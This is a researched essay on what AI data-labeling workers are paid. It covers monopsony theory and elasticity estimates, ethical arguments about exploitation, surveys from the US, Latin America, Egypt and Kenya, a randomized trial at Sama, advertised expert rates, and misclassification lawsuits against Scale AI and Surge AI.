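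This weakens Vitoria's test of many buyers and many sellers, because the effort of finding another job and the differences between jobs can hold pay down even with hundreds of employers in town. The usual wage at ten independent vendors may still not be competitive, so it is more informative to find out how many workers leave when one of them pays less.

### Pay and supply on Mechanical Turk

Researchers have used Amazon Mechanical Turk to label AI training data since the 2000s. Clients, called requesters, post small tasks on one public list, and workers can easily switch between them, so a requester who underpays would seem to have trouble keeping workers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) uses two kinds of evidence to measure how much power requesters have.

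The first was a record of almost everything on the site, made by a program that repeatedly copied the list of open tasks between 2014 and 2017, until Amazon blocked it. It yielded about 645,000 usable batches of tasks. If pay matters to workers, a better-paid batch should fill faster. In the raw data, better-paid batches seemed to fill more slowly, perhaps because they were longer or harder. So the researchers trained one model to predict a batch's pay from its description, time limit and other details, and another to predict how long it would stay open. Then they checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled sooner than predicted. They did, but a 10% higher reward shortened the wait by only about 0.8%, which implies an elasticity of 0.08.

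The second kind of evidence came from five experiments that had randomly varied the pay they offered workers. In two of them, workers finished a short task and could then choose to do more of it. The earliest, which Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser describe in *The Online Laboratory* (2010), paid 30 cents for some survey questions and a paragraph of transcription, then offered another paragraph at a random rate. The other three tested whether people would take a new job. Researchers posted a generic task and asked who wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided the volunteers into groups and showed each group the same new task at a different rate, which the other groups couldn't see.

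| Task | Pay offered | What it tested | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing text in Tagalog | 10 to 25 cents | Doing more of the same | 0.23 |
| Tagging sheets of the 1850 US census | 5 to 15 cents | Doing more of the same | 0.05 |
| Spotting differences | 50 cents or $1.50 | Taking a new task | 0.05 |
| Judging whether product reviews were positive | 3, 4 or 5 cents | Taking a new task | 0.07 |
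| Listing uses for a brick | 0, 5 or 25 cents | Taking a new task | 0.12 |

In the brick experiment, 52% of people offered nothing still did the task, compared with 69% of those offered 25 cents. The average elasticity across the five experiments, weighted by precision, was 0.14. Some of the individual estimates are too noisy to distinguish from zero, but they are consistent with each other and with the scraped data. In the journal version, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) estimate an elasticity of around 0.1, with little variation.

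The researchers suspect that workers' tastes differ and that good tasks are hard to find. The site lists pay per task without showing how long the task takes, so workers can't sort by hourly wage. Some requesters are also less reliable than others about approving payment. Amazon could fix much of this, but it has more reason to please requesters if they are quicker than workers to leave the site. In a summary for VoxEU, where economists present their research, the researchers add that if paid data work is this uncompetitive, it is perhaps no surprise that many companies pay their users nothing for data.

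### Why 9% is too simple

With an elasticity of 0.1, the formula gives a wage of 0.1/1.1, or about 9% of the value the work adds. If an hour of labeling were worth $30, the worker would get $2.73. Dube and colleagues give a looser figure of less than 20%. Their model has separate payments for starting a batch and for continuing it, and the elasticities for the two are added together. For example, 0.06 for starting and 0.14 for continuing make 0.2, so the worker gets a sixth of the value.

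Both figures are calculations of what a requester would do if it knew the elasticity and used all its market power. Nobody measured what the tasks were worth to the requesters.

Requesters may not pay anything close to the wage the formula predicts. If the work were worth $30 an hour and the elasticity were 0.1 at every wage, a requester that paid $6 instead of $2.73 would lose only about 5% of its profit. Because such an employer can more than double pay at so little cost, it can set wages by habit or a sense of fairness. Caldwell and colleagues cite a study of companies that began hiring managers with business degrees. Wages fell, profits rose and productivity didn't change, which suggests that those companies had power over pay that earlier managers had chosen not to use.

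Higher pay may also lead workers to label data more carefully. If it does, a company that pays very low wages gets sloppy labels, and its most profitable wage may be higher than the formula gives.

The 9% figure is also a prediction about much deeper pay cuts than the experiments tested, since they compared small payments with somewhat larger ones, such as 3 cents with 5. Elasticity can change as pay falls. In the vendor example, it is 2 at a wage of $20 but 6 at $12, because workers are closer to giving up. But Dube and colleagues found similar elasticities for low-paying and high-paying tasks, so this may matter less on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere.

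Workers also need time to react. One study in the review found an elasticity of 1 to 2 in the short run and 4 to 6 in the long run, and an experiment with a single offer measures only the short run.

Requesters may have even more power than the experiments found. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied 1,632 British workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They compared how the same people responded to pay in an emoji-counting experiment and in an ordinary week on the platform. Workers responded to unexpected changes in the experiment, where the pay was on the screen, but much less in the ordinary week, mainly because many hadn't kept track of what they earned. The study measured how much people work overall, not how readily they leave one employer, but workers who don't notice a pay cut are unlikely to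 quit over it.

### Estimates from other jobs

The Mechanical Turk figure is near the bottom of the research literature. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found that the answer depended heavily on the method. Studies that look at how many workers come or go when pay changes had a median elasticity of about 1.4. Studies that run the question backward, and look at how much pay rises when an employer hires more people, implied about 14. Caldwell and colleagues, with a newer list of 73 studies, found a median of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0. For an hour of work that adds $30, the formula gives:

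| Estimate | Elasticity | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Dube and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | 0.1 | $2.73 |
| Sokolova and Sorensen, median from workers' responses to pay | 1.4 | $17.50 |
| Caldwell and colleagues, median | 1.9 | $19.66 |
| Caldwell and colleagues, mean | 3.0 | $22.50 |
| Sokolova and Sorensen, median from the backward method | 14 | $28.00 |

A study of American veterans' hospitals, where a new law raised nurses' pay, also found 0.1, the same low figure as for Mechanical Turk. A study of a Mexican government program that randomized the salaries it offered found about 2, closer to the middle of the range.

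Published estimates may also be too high. A negative elasticity would mean that raising pay drives workers away, so researchers who find one tend to assume it is a mistake and leave it unpublished. Sokolova and Sorensen estimate that clearly positive results are more than 20 times as likely to be published as negative ones. One correction for this bias lowered the average estimate from studies of workers' responses to about 0.16, close to the Mechanical Turk result.

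The corrected elasticity of 0.16 can't be a guide to pay in the whole economy, though. Caldwell and colleagues point out that even an elasticity of 3 implies that workers get between 47% and 60% of national income, and the lower end is already below their actual share. By the same arithmetic, an elasticity of 0.16 would leave them about a tenth. Either the corrected elasticity is too low, or employers use only part of their power. Sokolova and Sorensen (2021), in the published version of their analysis, suggest that labor market institutions may keep employers from using a substantial part of that power.

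### From microtasks to data vendors

The Mechanical Turk data ended in 2017, and a worker choosing between tasks worth a few cents has little in common with a doctor who checks medical answers by the hour and could be doing well-paid clinical work instead. Lambert describes vendors that are short of workers, and such employers usually have to care what workers think of the pay. None of the 73 studies in the review covers the vendors that now recruit experts for AI laboratories, but an elasticity of 0.1 seems very unlikely for these experts.

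The result is more relevant to routine labeling. Vendors often pay by the task, so workers can't easily compare hourly earnings before signing up. Pay for similar work also varies widely between platforms, which would be unlikely if workers moved freely to the best-paying one. In one experiment, Uber offered some drivers 10% to 50% more per trip for a week, and those who could also drive for its rival Lyft responded significantly more strongly. This suggests that workers are more responsive to pay when they have an alternative, so annotators with accounts on several platforms should be harder to underpay than those who depend on one.

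A supply chain can reduce the wage twice. In the example, an hour of work was worth $30 to the vendor because of what its clients paid. Now suppose a single developer buys all of the vendor's labeling, and an hour is worth $30 to the developer instead. The vendor has the same workers as before and will supply more hours only if the developer raises its price. The developer therefore buys fewer hours to keep the price down, just as the vendor does with its workers. If both maximize profit, the developer buys 50 hours at $20, and the vendor pays its workers $15. With two buyers limiting their purchases instead of one, the wage falls by $5 and the hours fall by half.

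A worker who compares her $15 with the vendor's $20 would find a markdown of $5. The rest of the markdown is at the developer, whose revenue she can't see and whose name she may not know. An investigation of the vendor's accounts alone would miss two-thirds of the total.

### The competitive wage as a standard of fairness

If workers would have earned $30 in a competitive market, a vendor that pays them $20 may owe them the other $10. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer gave the best-known defense of this kind of standard in his 1996 book *Exploitation*. *The Exploitation of Work* (2016), a survey of the debate, defines wrongful exploitation of workers as wrongfully taking advantage of their vulnerability to benefit from their labor. Philosophers disagree about what makes this wrongful. Wertheimer argued that an exchange is unfair when its price differs from the one that informed buyers and sellers,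 with no special hold over each other, would agree on in a competitive market.

Aquinas's stranded traveler shows the appeal of this idea. If there were ten mule owners at the crossroads, he would pay the usual price, even though he needed to get home just as badly. So competition prevents a seller from profiting from one buyer's trouble, without anyone having to decide what a mule is really worth. Wertheimer's standard also applies where common estimation fails because there is no real market to observe.

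Calculating the amount owed under this standard requires knowing the elasticity. An investigator who knows the $20 wage but not the value of the work can calculate that value as V = w(1 + 1/e). If the elasticity is 14, the work is worth $21.43 an hour and the worker is underpaid by $1.43. If it is 1.4, she is underpaid by $14.29. If it is 0.1, the work would be worth $220 an hour, which is absurd for most labeling. All three elasticities come from serious research, so a court or a union would need evidence about the particular employer before naming a figure.

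Even the exact elasticity isn't enough to work out what a worker is owed if each extra hour is worth less than the one before. Suppose the hundredth hour of labeling adds $30 but the hundred-and-fiftieth adds only $25, because the developer needs the later labels less. The vendor still buys 100 hours at $20 each. Competing vendors would buy 150 hours, and the wage would settle at $25. The worker would then be owed $5 an hour instead of $10, even though her own job is the same.

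Even with perfect data, the standard corrects only for the employer's power. Like the scholastic market price, it does not depend on what the worker needs to live on. If dozens of vendors compete fiercely for workers and an hour of labeling brings in $2, the competitive wage is $2.

### A bad job against no job

Many defenders of low-paid work say that the competitive wage is irrelevant. They argue that the annotator chose the job, so it must be better than her alternatives, and a company that improves her life can't be wronging her. This argument comes from debates about sweatshops, but it also applies to labeling data at $2 an hour.

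In *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, Zwolinski (2007) argues that taking sweatshop jobs away is wrong, other things being equal, because it would override the workers' choice and probably harm them. He argues that most sweatshop workers choose their jobs, even if they have few options, and that this is strong evidence that they prefer the job to the alternatives. The choice is also central to their lives, since they work to survive and to educate their children. Zwolinski aims this argument at import bans, boycotts and laws that make labor prohibitively expensive.

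Zwolinski argues only that outsiders shouldn't take the job away. He says he isn't trying to show that an employer treats its workers permissibly, and his argument leaves open whether the employer should pay more. He compares the worker with the victim of a mugger who demands his money or his life. The victim prefers to hand over his wallet, and a bystander who stopped him from doing so would make things worse, but the victim's choice doesn't make the mugging acceptable.

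A stronger principle, which philosophers call the nonworseness claim, would also protect the employer. As Landstrom states it, a voluntary exchange that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no exchange. An essay in Noema, an American magazine, shows how this conflicts with what many people believe, which is that sweatshops wrongfully exploit their workers but a company does nothing wrong if it never hires those workers. If the nonworseness claim is true, these beliefs can't both be right, because the company that hires the workers leaves them better off than the one that doesn't.

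Monopsony undermines the practical case for leaving low pay alone. In the vendor example, a $25 minimum takes away the $20 job, as Zwolinski would object, but the workers get a better-paid job instead and the vendor buys 50 more hours of work. The warning that workers must choose between a low wage and no job is false whenever the employer could pay more and still want them, though it may be true of a vendor that already pays what the work brings in. So anyone who relies on the warning has to show which kind of employer they are defending.

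An employer can make the nonworseness claim even if paying more wouldn't eliminate jobs. It might admit that it could easily pay $25 and still insist that $20 is better for the worker than nothing, which is what it was free to offer. Faraci's *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* describes such a case. An owner pays an employee too little to meet his basic needs, although she could pay more and still make a profit, and his pay is a small fraction of what his work earns her. He accepts because every other option is worse.

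One reply is that people can be free not to start something and still have duties once they start. A doctor on vacation may have no obligation to treat a stranger's infected cut. If she decides to treat it, though, she can't clean only half the wound to save antiseptic she doesn't need, on the grounds that half is better than none. She was free to walk past because helping would have been some trouble to her, but that doesn't entitle her to help badly when doing it properly takes almost no extra effort. This reply works best against an employer that could raise pay at little expense. In the example, going from $20 to $25 costs the vendor a quarter of its profit, so it could fairly ask why it should give that up. One answer, based on the competitive wage, is that the vendor made that money only because its workers had nowhere better to go.

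Barnes, in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, thinks applying the claim to sweatshops is misleading because it compares one offer with no offer and ignores the conditions that made such a bad offer attractive. Landstrom argues that people who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to put its victims in double binds, where every available choice sets them back. By this reasoning, even a vendor in a fully competitive market may owe something for its part in keeping workers' options poor. But the amount owed is much harder to calculate than a markdown, and it isn't clear why the vendor should pay it rather than governments or customers.

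In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci concludes that a wage can be wrong even when outsiders should tolerate it, because sometimes we should allow wrongdoing in order to do more good. That is sensible advice about boycotts, which can end the job along with the low pay. But it is no reason to oppose a minimum wage between $20 and $30 in a market like the vendor's, because the workers would keep their jobs and the employer would still make money.

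## What data workers are paid

Vendors and AI companies seldom publish payroll records, so most evidence on data workers' pay comes from researchers, unions and journalists who ask workers directly. Their samples are small and consist mostly of volunteers. In these surveys, typical pay ranges from about $1 an hour in Kenya and Egypt to $15 in the United States, while specialist jobs are now advertised at $100 or more.

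### Paid hours and unpaid hours in the United States

The main American figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organizes workers at Google's parent company. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks.

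Much of the job happens outside those 29 hours. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Some also trained for projects without pay.

An effective rate takes this into account by dividing what a worker keeps by all the time the job takes:

effective rate = (w × P − C) / (P + U)

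A data worker's effective hourly rate is her pay minus her work expenses, divided by her total hours, paid and unpaid. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours a week makes $435. If she also waits eight hours without pay, her effective rate is $435 / 37, or about $11.76, which is 22% less than her stated rate. If she also spends $20 a week on internet access and equipment, it falls to $11.22.

The median survey respondent waited between three and eight hours. The effective rate is $13.59 with a three-hour wait and $11.76 with an eight-hour wait, so $11.76 is a fair estimate for a worker who waits a lot but too low for a typical one.

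Time limits can cut pay further. Some respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a vendor pays only for the estimated time, a worker on $15 an hour who spends 15 minutes on a 10-minute task earns $10 an hour.

A union that wants to organize these workers has a reason to publicize bad pay, and people with complaints are more likely to answer its questions. Both could make the survey's median too low. But the median could also be too high, because workers who have organized may earn more. Appen's American workers on a Google project had won a raise to $14.50 an hour, close to the median. Without pay slips to settle the matter, the figures depend on workers' memories, and many of the British platform workers Adamo and Cantarella studied hadn't kept track of their earnings.

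The survey is stronger evidence of hardship than of an exact wage. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Even if the sample is somewhat unrepresentative, some people who train AI for the world's richest companies evidently can't live on their pay.

### Latin America and Egypt

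International platforms usually pay a few cents or dollars per task, and workers fit the tasks around other jobs. To learn who does this work, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues posted a questionnaire with more than 100 questions as a paid task on the US-based platform Microworkers (*The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, 2025). For the Spanish-speaking countries, they also recruited respondents through Clickworker.

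| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Years | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2021–22 |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Did more than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Data work was main source of income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| Spent the earnings on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |
| Had a university degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |

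These monthly figures are for part-time work. Brazilians averaged about 15.5 hours a week, so $112 a month is roughly $1.67 an hour. Earnings also varied widely. In Argentina, a third of respondents earned almost nothing and a few earned a lot, so the typical worker made less than the $83 average.

The same small sum can matter much more to workers in one country than in another. Argentine data workers mostly used platforms to get dollars while inflation reduced the value of their salaries, and more than half saved the money. Registered employees in Argentina earned $614 a month on average, so data work was a sideline. In Venezuela the average wage was $138 a month, too little to buy a household's basic food, and three-quarters of respondents lived mainly on platform work.

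Venezuelans did the most tasks and earned the least. The researchers attribute this partly to the Venezuelans' willingness to take even the worst-paid work, such as solving captchas, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. Platforms paid $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand captchas. At ten seconds each, that works out to between 18 and 54 cents an hour.

Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, has spent years studying data workers. In his 2026 book *Platform Extractivism*, based on research into three platforms in Venezuela, he argues that companies supplying AI training data profit from economic crisis. He said in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*) that the pandemic forced him to do the fieldwork online, which probably left out people whose power or internet connection was too unreliable for a long call. His work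 is most useful for showing what keeps such low-paid labor going. The pay doesn't cover the full cost of the work, and Venezuelan workers depend on informal support from relatives and neighbors, so part of that cost falls on their families.

A platform can take on some of these risks. Remotasks, a subsidiary of the American data company Scale AI, ran a pilot program in Venezuela from March 2020 to April 2021. The program offered workers training and minimum hourly wages, according to *How do platforms pay data workers?* by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro. With hourly pay, unlike pay per task, the company rather than the worker bears the cost when a task takes longer than expected.

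Some workers think well of the job. For *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean*, Williams, De Los Santos and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 16 countries who worked on the platform Toloka. Respondents reported pride in the work, respect from family and friends, and a sense that it was a first step toward financial independence, but they also felt cut off from other workers. These findings don't contradict the earnings figures, since people can be proud of a job that underpays them, but they do count against describing all data workers as victims.

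*Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 639 people on Microworkers and Clickworker, conducted in Arabic between May and September 2024. Respondents earned on average $1.22 an hour and $58.76 a month, which is less than half the minimum wage of about $147.

That comparison sets part-time earnings against a full-time wage, because respondents spent 12.3 hours a week on the platforms. At 40 hours a week, $1.22 an hour would come to about $211 a month, which is more than the minimum wage and slightly more than Egypt's average salary of roughly $195. The hourly figure is approximate, since dividing monthly earnings by monthly hours gives about $1.10, but hourly pay on these platforms doesn't look especially low by Egyptian standards.

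Respondents couldn't count on steady work. Nearly half had made less than $30 in the previous month, and the largest group had earnings that varied widely from month to month. Payment could also be slow. One worker said Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and the worker then had to wait until the start of the next month to receive them. To bring their earnings home, 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates.

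Location also affects pay on a single platform. A 2018 report for the International Labour Organization, cited by Tubaro and colleagues, found that people on the same international platforms averaged $4.70 an hour in North America, $3.00 in Europe and Central Asia, and $1.33 in Africa. Some of the gap exists because clients reserve many of the best-paid tasks for workers in certain countries, most often in North America. The scholastic rule of common estimation is hard to apply to online work because it is unclear whether the market is Nairobi or the whole world, though in practice clients often decide that by choosing who can see a task.

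### Kenya since 2023

Kenya became the best-known case in 2023, when Time magazine reported that Kenyans were earning less than $2 an hour to classify disturbing text for OpenAI. Their employer was Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. The text they classified helped train ChatGPT's safety systems.

CBS News later reported that this kind of work paid $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, and reviewed documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour per worker. Sama says it paid a fair wage for the region.

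The difference of at least $10.50 isn't all profit, because Sama also had to pay for offices, managers, recruitment and benefits. If those cost $6 an hour, $6.50 was left for wages and profit, and a worker on $2 got about 31% of it; if they cost $10, $2.50 was left and she got 80%. Only Sama's accounts could show which is closer, and a monopsony calculation can't give an amount without the actual cost.

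Two newer surveys give an idea of Kenyan pay since then. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) wrote a questionnaire with the African Content Moderators Union, which sent it out through its network. Content moderators check social media posts and remove harmful ones, and their decisions also become training data for automated filters. Of the 81 respondents, 78 were moderators, 18 of whom also labeled data, and three only labeled data. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya.

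Of the 58 people who answered the question about pay, 34 were in the bracket of $251 to $500 a month, 13 earned less, nine earned more, and two preferred not to say. Kenya's average monthly earnings are $590. For someone who works nine hours a day, 22 days a month, $251 to $500 a month is between $1.27 and $2.53 an hour.

Of the 81 respondents, 67 were out of work when they answered. Several of the union officials who helped with the study had lost jobs at the companies it covers and regard this as retaliation. Former employees may speak more freely than current ones, but they may also be angrier. Some were also remembering pay from years before. The researchers call the study exploratory and don't claim it represents the whole workforce.

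The most recent figures are in *Life After Meta* (2026), from WageIndicator, a foundation that collects pay data. Together with the Data Labelers Association, it surveyed Kenyan workers and published the first results in June 2026. Among the 57 respondents, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings (about $200) in the previous month and women earned 21,850 (nearly $170). These amounts include only pay from each person's main platform or employer. A man who earned the average and worked 45 hours a week would have made about $1 an hour.

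After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. It also compared their pay with its Living Tariff, which adds the costs of self-employment, such as insurance, internet and electricity, to the cost of living. Two in ten men and no women reached that level. Women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month.

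WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* explains that the association recruited respondents through its own channels, so the sample probably leans toward people who want better conditions. The timing was also unusual, because Meta had just ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 Kenyans had lost their jobs. Still, neither survey suggests that routine data work in Kenya pays much more than it did in 2023.

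Pay has fallen for some workers. One Kenyan told WageIndicator that he earned $10 to $20 an hour in 2020, when he thinks he was among the first in the country to join Remotasks, but that he earned less per project as more people signed up (*Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). This could happen even if no employer used market power, because a growing supply of workers also lowers the competitive wage.

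### A randomized trial at Sama

Surveys can show what data workers earn, but not what they would have earned without the job. A trial in Nairobi comes closer to answering that. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, worked with 1,115 young people from poor neighborhoods who had applied for Sama's free two-week course in digital skills. They assigned the applicants at random to three groups:

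- 281 people got neither the course nor a job referral.
- 286 people took the course but couldn't apply for jobs at Sama.
- 548 people took the course and got a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass interviews.

About half of the referral group ended up working at Sama, tagging images and preparing datasets. After about two and a half years, the referral group was earning 37% more than the control group, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. That is a gain of roughly 5,000 shillings a month. If the whole gain went to the half who got jobs at Sama, each of them gained about 10,000. Women in the referral group gained 60% and men 26%. The group's unemployment rate was also 10 percentage points lower.

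The course didn't help people who took it without a job referral. After 16 months they were doing worse than people who got neither, perhaps because they were holding out for technology jobs, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, attributes the gains to the people who went on to work at Sama.

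This study provides the strongest evidence about any data work employer because it assigned people to groups at random. The three groups were alike at the start except that both course groups had been working fewer hours, so later differences are probably effects of the program. In both the referral group and the comparison group, about 85% of people answered the final survey. The results also held among people interviewed before the pandemic.

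The gain came mostly from more work. The referral group worked 22% more hours than the comparison group, so earnings per hour rose only about 12%. In a city where 30% of the comparison group had no job, a steady salaried job was valuable even at a modest hourly rate. Tubaro and colleagues, studying supply chains in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, also found that jobs at firms with a management structure were more stable than work through marketplaces.

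Sama paid workers an average of $301 a month including benefits, about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. For a month of 22 nine-hour days, that is $1.52 an hour, about an eighth of the $12.50 that OpenAI later paid for an hour of a worker's time.

Zwolinski's defense of sweatshop jobs depends on the claim that workers are better off with the job than without it, and the trial supports that claim for these applicants. People in the referral group were also more satisfied with their lives, by half a point on a zero-to-ten scale. But the trial didn't measure what an hour of labeling was worth to Sama or its clients, so it can't show whether Sama could have paid more. It also ended in 2020, before the work that Time reported on, and its participants mainly labeled images, so its findings may not apply to people who read descriptions of abuse all day.

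### Whether disturbing work pays more

The Data Labelers Association represents workers who often earn a few dollars a day. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day in Kenya watching pornography and annotating each frame for an AI data company. He then started a second job exchanging sexual messages with lonely strangers under invented identities. He told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and that the work damaged his marriage.

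Economists would expect such work to pay extra. If two jobs are otherwise alike, an employer should have to offer more to fill the one that is more unpleasant or dangerous. This extra pay, called a compensating differential, depends on workers knowing what the job involves and having other jobs they could take.

Those conditions are often not met. Of the 63 people who told Pidoux and colleagues about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 a lack of psychological support. Forty complained of unclear expectations, and 42 of strict confidentiality agreements, which make it harder for former workers to warn new applicants. Some outsourcing companies call moderators "customer service representatives", and a person who accepts a job under that title can't bargain over having to view images that nobody mentioned.

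The available figures show little sign of higher pay for disturbing material. Most of the moderators in the African questionnaire earned less than the Kenyan average. They earned somewhat more than the labelers in the 2026 survey, but the difference could come from hours alone, because the moderators mostly worked full days for outsourcing companies while many of the labelers worked task by task on platforms. The best test would be to compare the same workers' pay for disturbing and ordinary material, but no study in this literature does so.

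Harm can also take months to appear, which makes it hard to price in advance. Suppose a moderator earns $300 a month for a year and then needs weekly therapy for six months at $30 a session. The therapy costs $780, or almost 22% of everything she earned. Her employer could have covered it by paying her $65 more a month or by paying for the treatment itself. Paying for treatment makes more sense because nobody knows beforehand which workers will need it. It also fits Vitoria's instruction to count a seller's expenses, labor and risk where the market price isn't trustworthy.

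More money doesn't make every exposure to disturbing material acceptable. Shorter shifts, the right to refuse certain material and access to counseling reduce the harm, while a higher wage mainly compensates for it. An employer could also use a premium to attract the people who need money most, who are the least able to stop once the work starts to hurt them.

### Experts and advertised rates

As AI models have improved, developers have needed people who can check a proof or a diagnosis, and they pay these experts more than other data workers. AFP (2025) found that Outlier, another Scale AI subsidiary, listed work for experts in biology, Malay and computer coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour. By October 2026, some platforms were offering lawyers, bankers and other professionals $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

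*The AI Training Rate Card* gives the broadest view of these offers. It comes from AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board that collects ads from the public pages of AI training platforms, and covers the 28 days ending on December 4, 2026, when the board listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90, six times the median that American data workers reported in the 2025 survey. The real gap is probably smaller, because the first figure is what platforms advertise and the second is what workers say they received.

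Rates for similar work vary enormously. Among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in a typical category advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The widest gap was in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24, a ratio of 12.5. Narrower fields also show large gaps:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
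|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Pay would vary this way if searching for work is hard and each platform has some power to set its own pay, as on Mechanical Turk, but there are other explanations.

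The categories are broad. "Medicine and nursing" could include both a surgeon judging treatment plans and a nursing student checking terminology, and platforms may specialize in one or the other. Some platforms hire in countries with lower wages, which probably explains part of the difference in pay outside the US-only figures. Comparing only the highest and lowest platforms also exaggerates the variation, because extreme values are more likely among 18 platforms than among three.

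Even a real difference in pay for identical work wouldn't show who is underpaid. Suppose one platform pays a doctor $37 an hour and earns $45 from the client, while another pays $180 and earns $400. The markdown is $8 for the first doctor and $220 for the second, so the second has the larger claim under the competitive standard, although she is paid almost five times as much. Job ads also don't show how many workers leave when a platform cuts its rate.

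An advertised rate also doesn't guarantee work. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job ads that the platform Mindrift posted between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Mindrift said these were "gigs", not jobs, and many Mindrift workers described going weeks or months without any tasks after joining. Posada told Hendrix that gig-style terms were spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

The nurse who rates medical answers could therefore be misled by comparing the advertised rates of the two platforms in the table. Suppose the platform advertising $180 an hour gives her four paid hours a week but expects six unpaid hours of tests and waiting. She earns $720 for ten hours, or $72 an hour. If the platform advertising $37 an hour gives her 20 paid hours and one unpaid hour, she earns $740 for 21 hours, or about $35 an hour. The first platform still pays about twice as much for her time,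 but she earns $20 more a week from the second, and she may reasonably choose it if she needs a regular income.

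## Legal minimums and collective bargaining for data workers

Data workers' legal status mostly determines whether a vendor may leave their waiting and training time unpaid. Minimum wage laws generally protect employees, but platforms usually sign up data workers as independent contractors, whom the law treats as small businesses that agree on their own prices. An employee who ends up with $5 an hour can usually sue for the rest of the minimum wage, while a contractor generally cannot, so lawsuits over data workers' pay tend to begin with an argument about status.

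### California's three-part test

California presumes that a worker is an employee. A company that wants to treat her as a contractor has to prove three things, which lawyers call the ABC test:

- A: She is free from the company's control, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: Her work falls outside the company's usual business.
- C: She runs an established business of her own doing the same kind of work.

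Suppose the American annotator who earned $15 an hour for 29 hours, and waited another eight without pay, lives in Fresno. Her vendor sets a time limit for each task, takes screenshots while she works, and doesn't let her negotiate the rate. The vendor could argue that she chooses her own hours, which might help it on part A of the test. But it fails part B because it sells labeled data and she labels data, and it fails part C because she has no other clients. Failing any one part is enough to make her an employee.

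California's minimum wage is $16.90 an hour in 2026. If the eight hours of waiting count as work, the vendor owed her at least $625 for the week but paid $435, which is $190 short. If only the other 29 hours count, she is $55 short. As an employee, she could also reclaim work expenses, such as the $20 she might spend on internet access and equipment.

### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former data worker for Scale AI, filed a class action in San Francisco on behalf of people who had worked for it as contractors. He alleged that Scale monitored them with periodic screenshots, cut their pay when a task ran past its time estimate and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. Within weeks, workers on Scale's Outlier platform filed a separate suit, saying that the company had them write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological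 safeguards.

Scale disputed the claims. It told Silva that workers on its Remotasks platform "choose when and how much they work" and that the company has measures to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval without deciding who was right, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The fund covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020, and February 28, 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar cases, thinks Scale settled partly because the ABC test is hard for such a company to pass. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. If 10,000 people claimed a share, they would average $1,250 each before lawyers' fees,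 less than the Fresno annotator's shortfall over seven weeks.

Surge AI faces a similar class action, filed in the same court in May 2025. In *AI Taskers and Trainers*, which summarizes both suits, the workers' lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm accuse Surge of deliberately misclassifying its workers and failing to pay the minimum wage, overtime, training time and expenses. Clarkson lists only these allegations against Surge, though it would have every reason to publicize a win.

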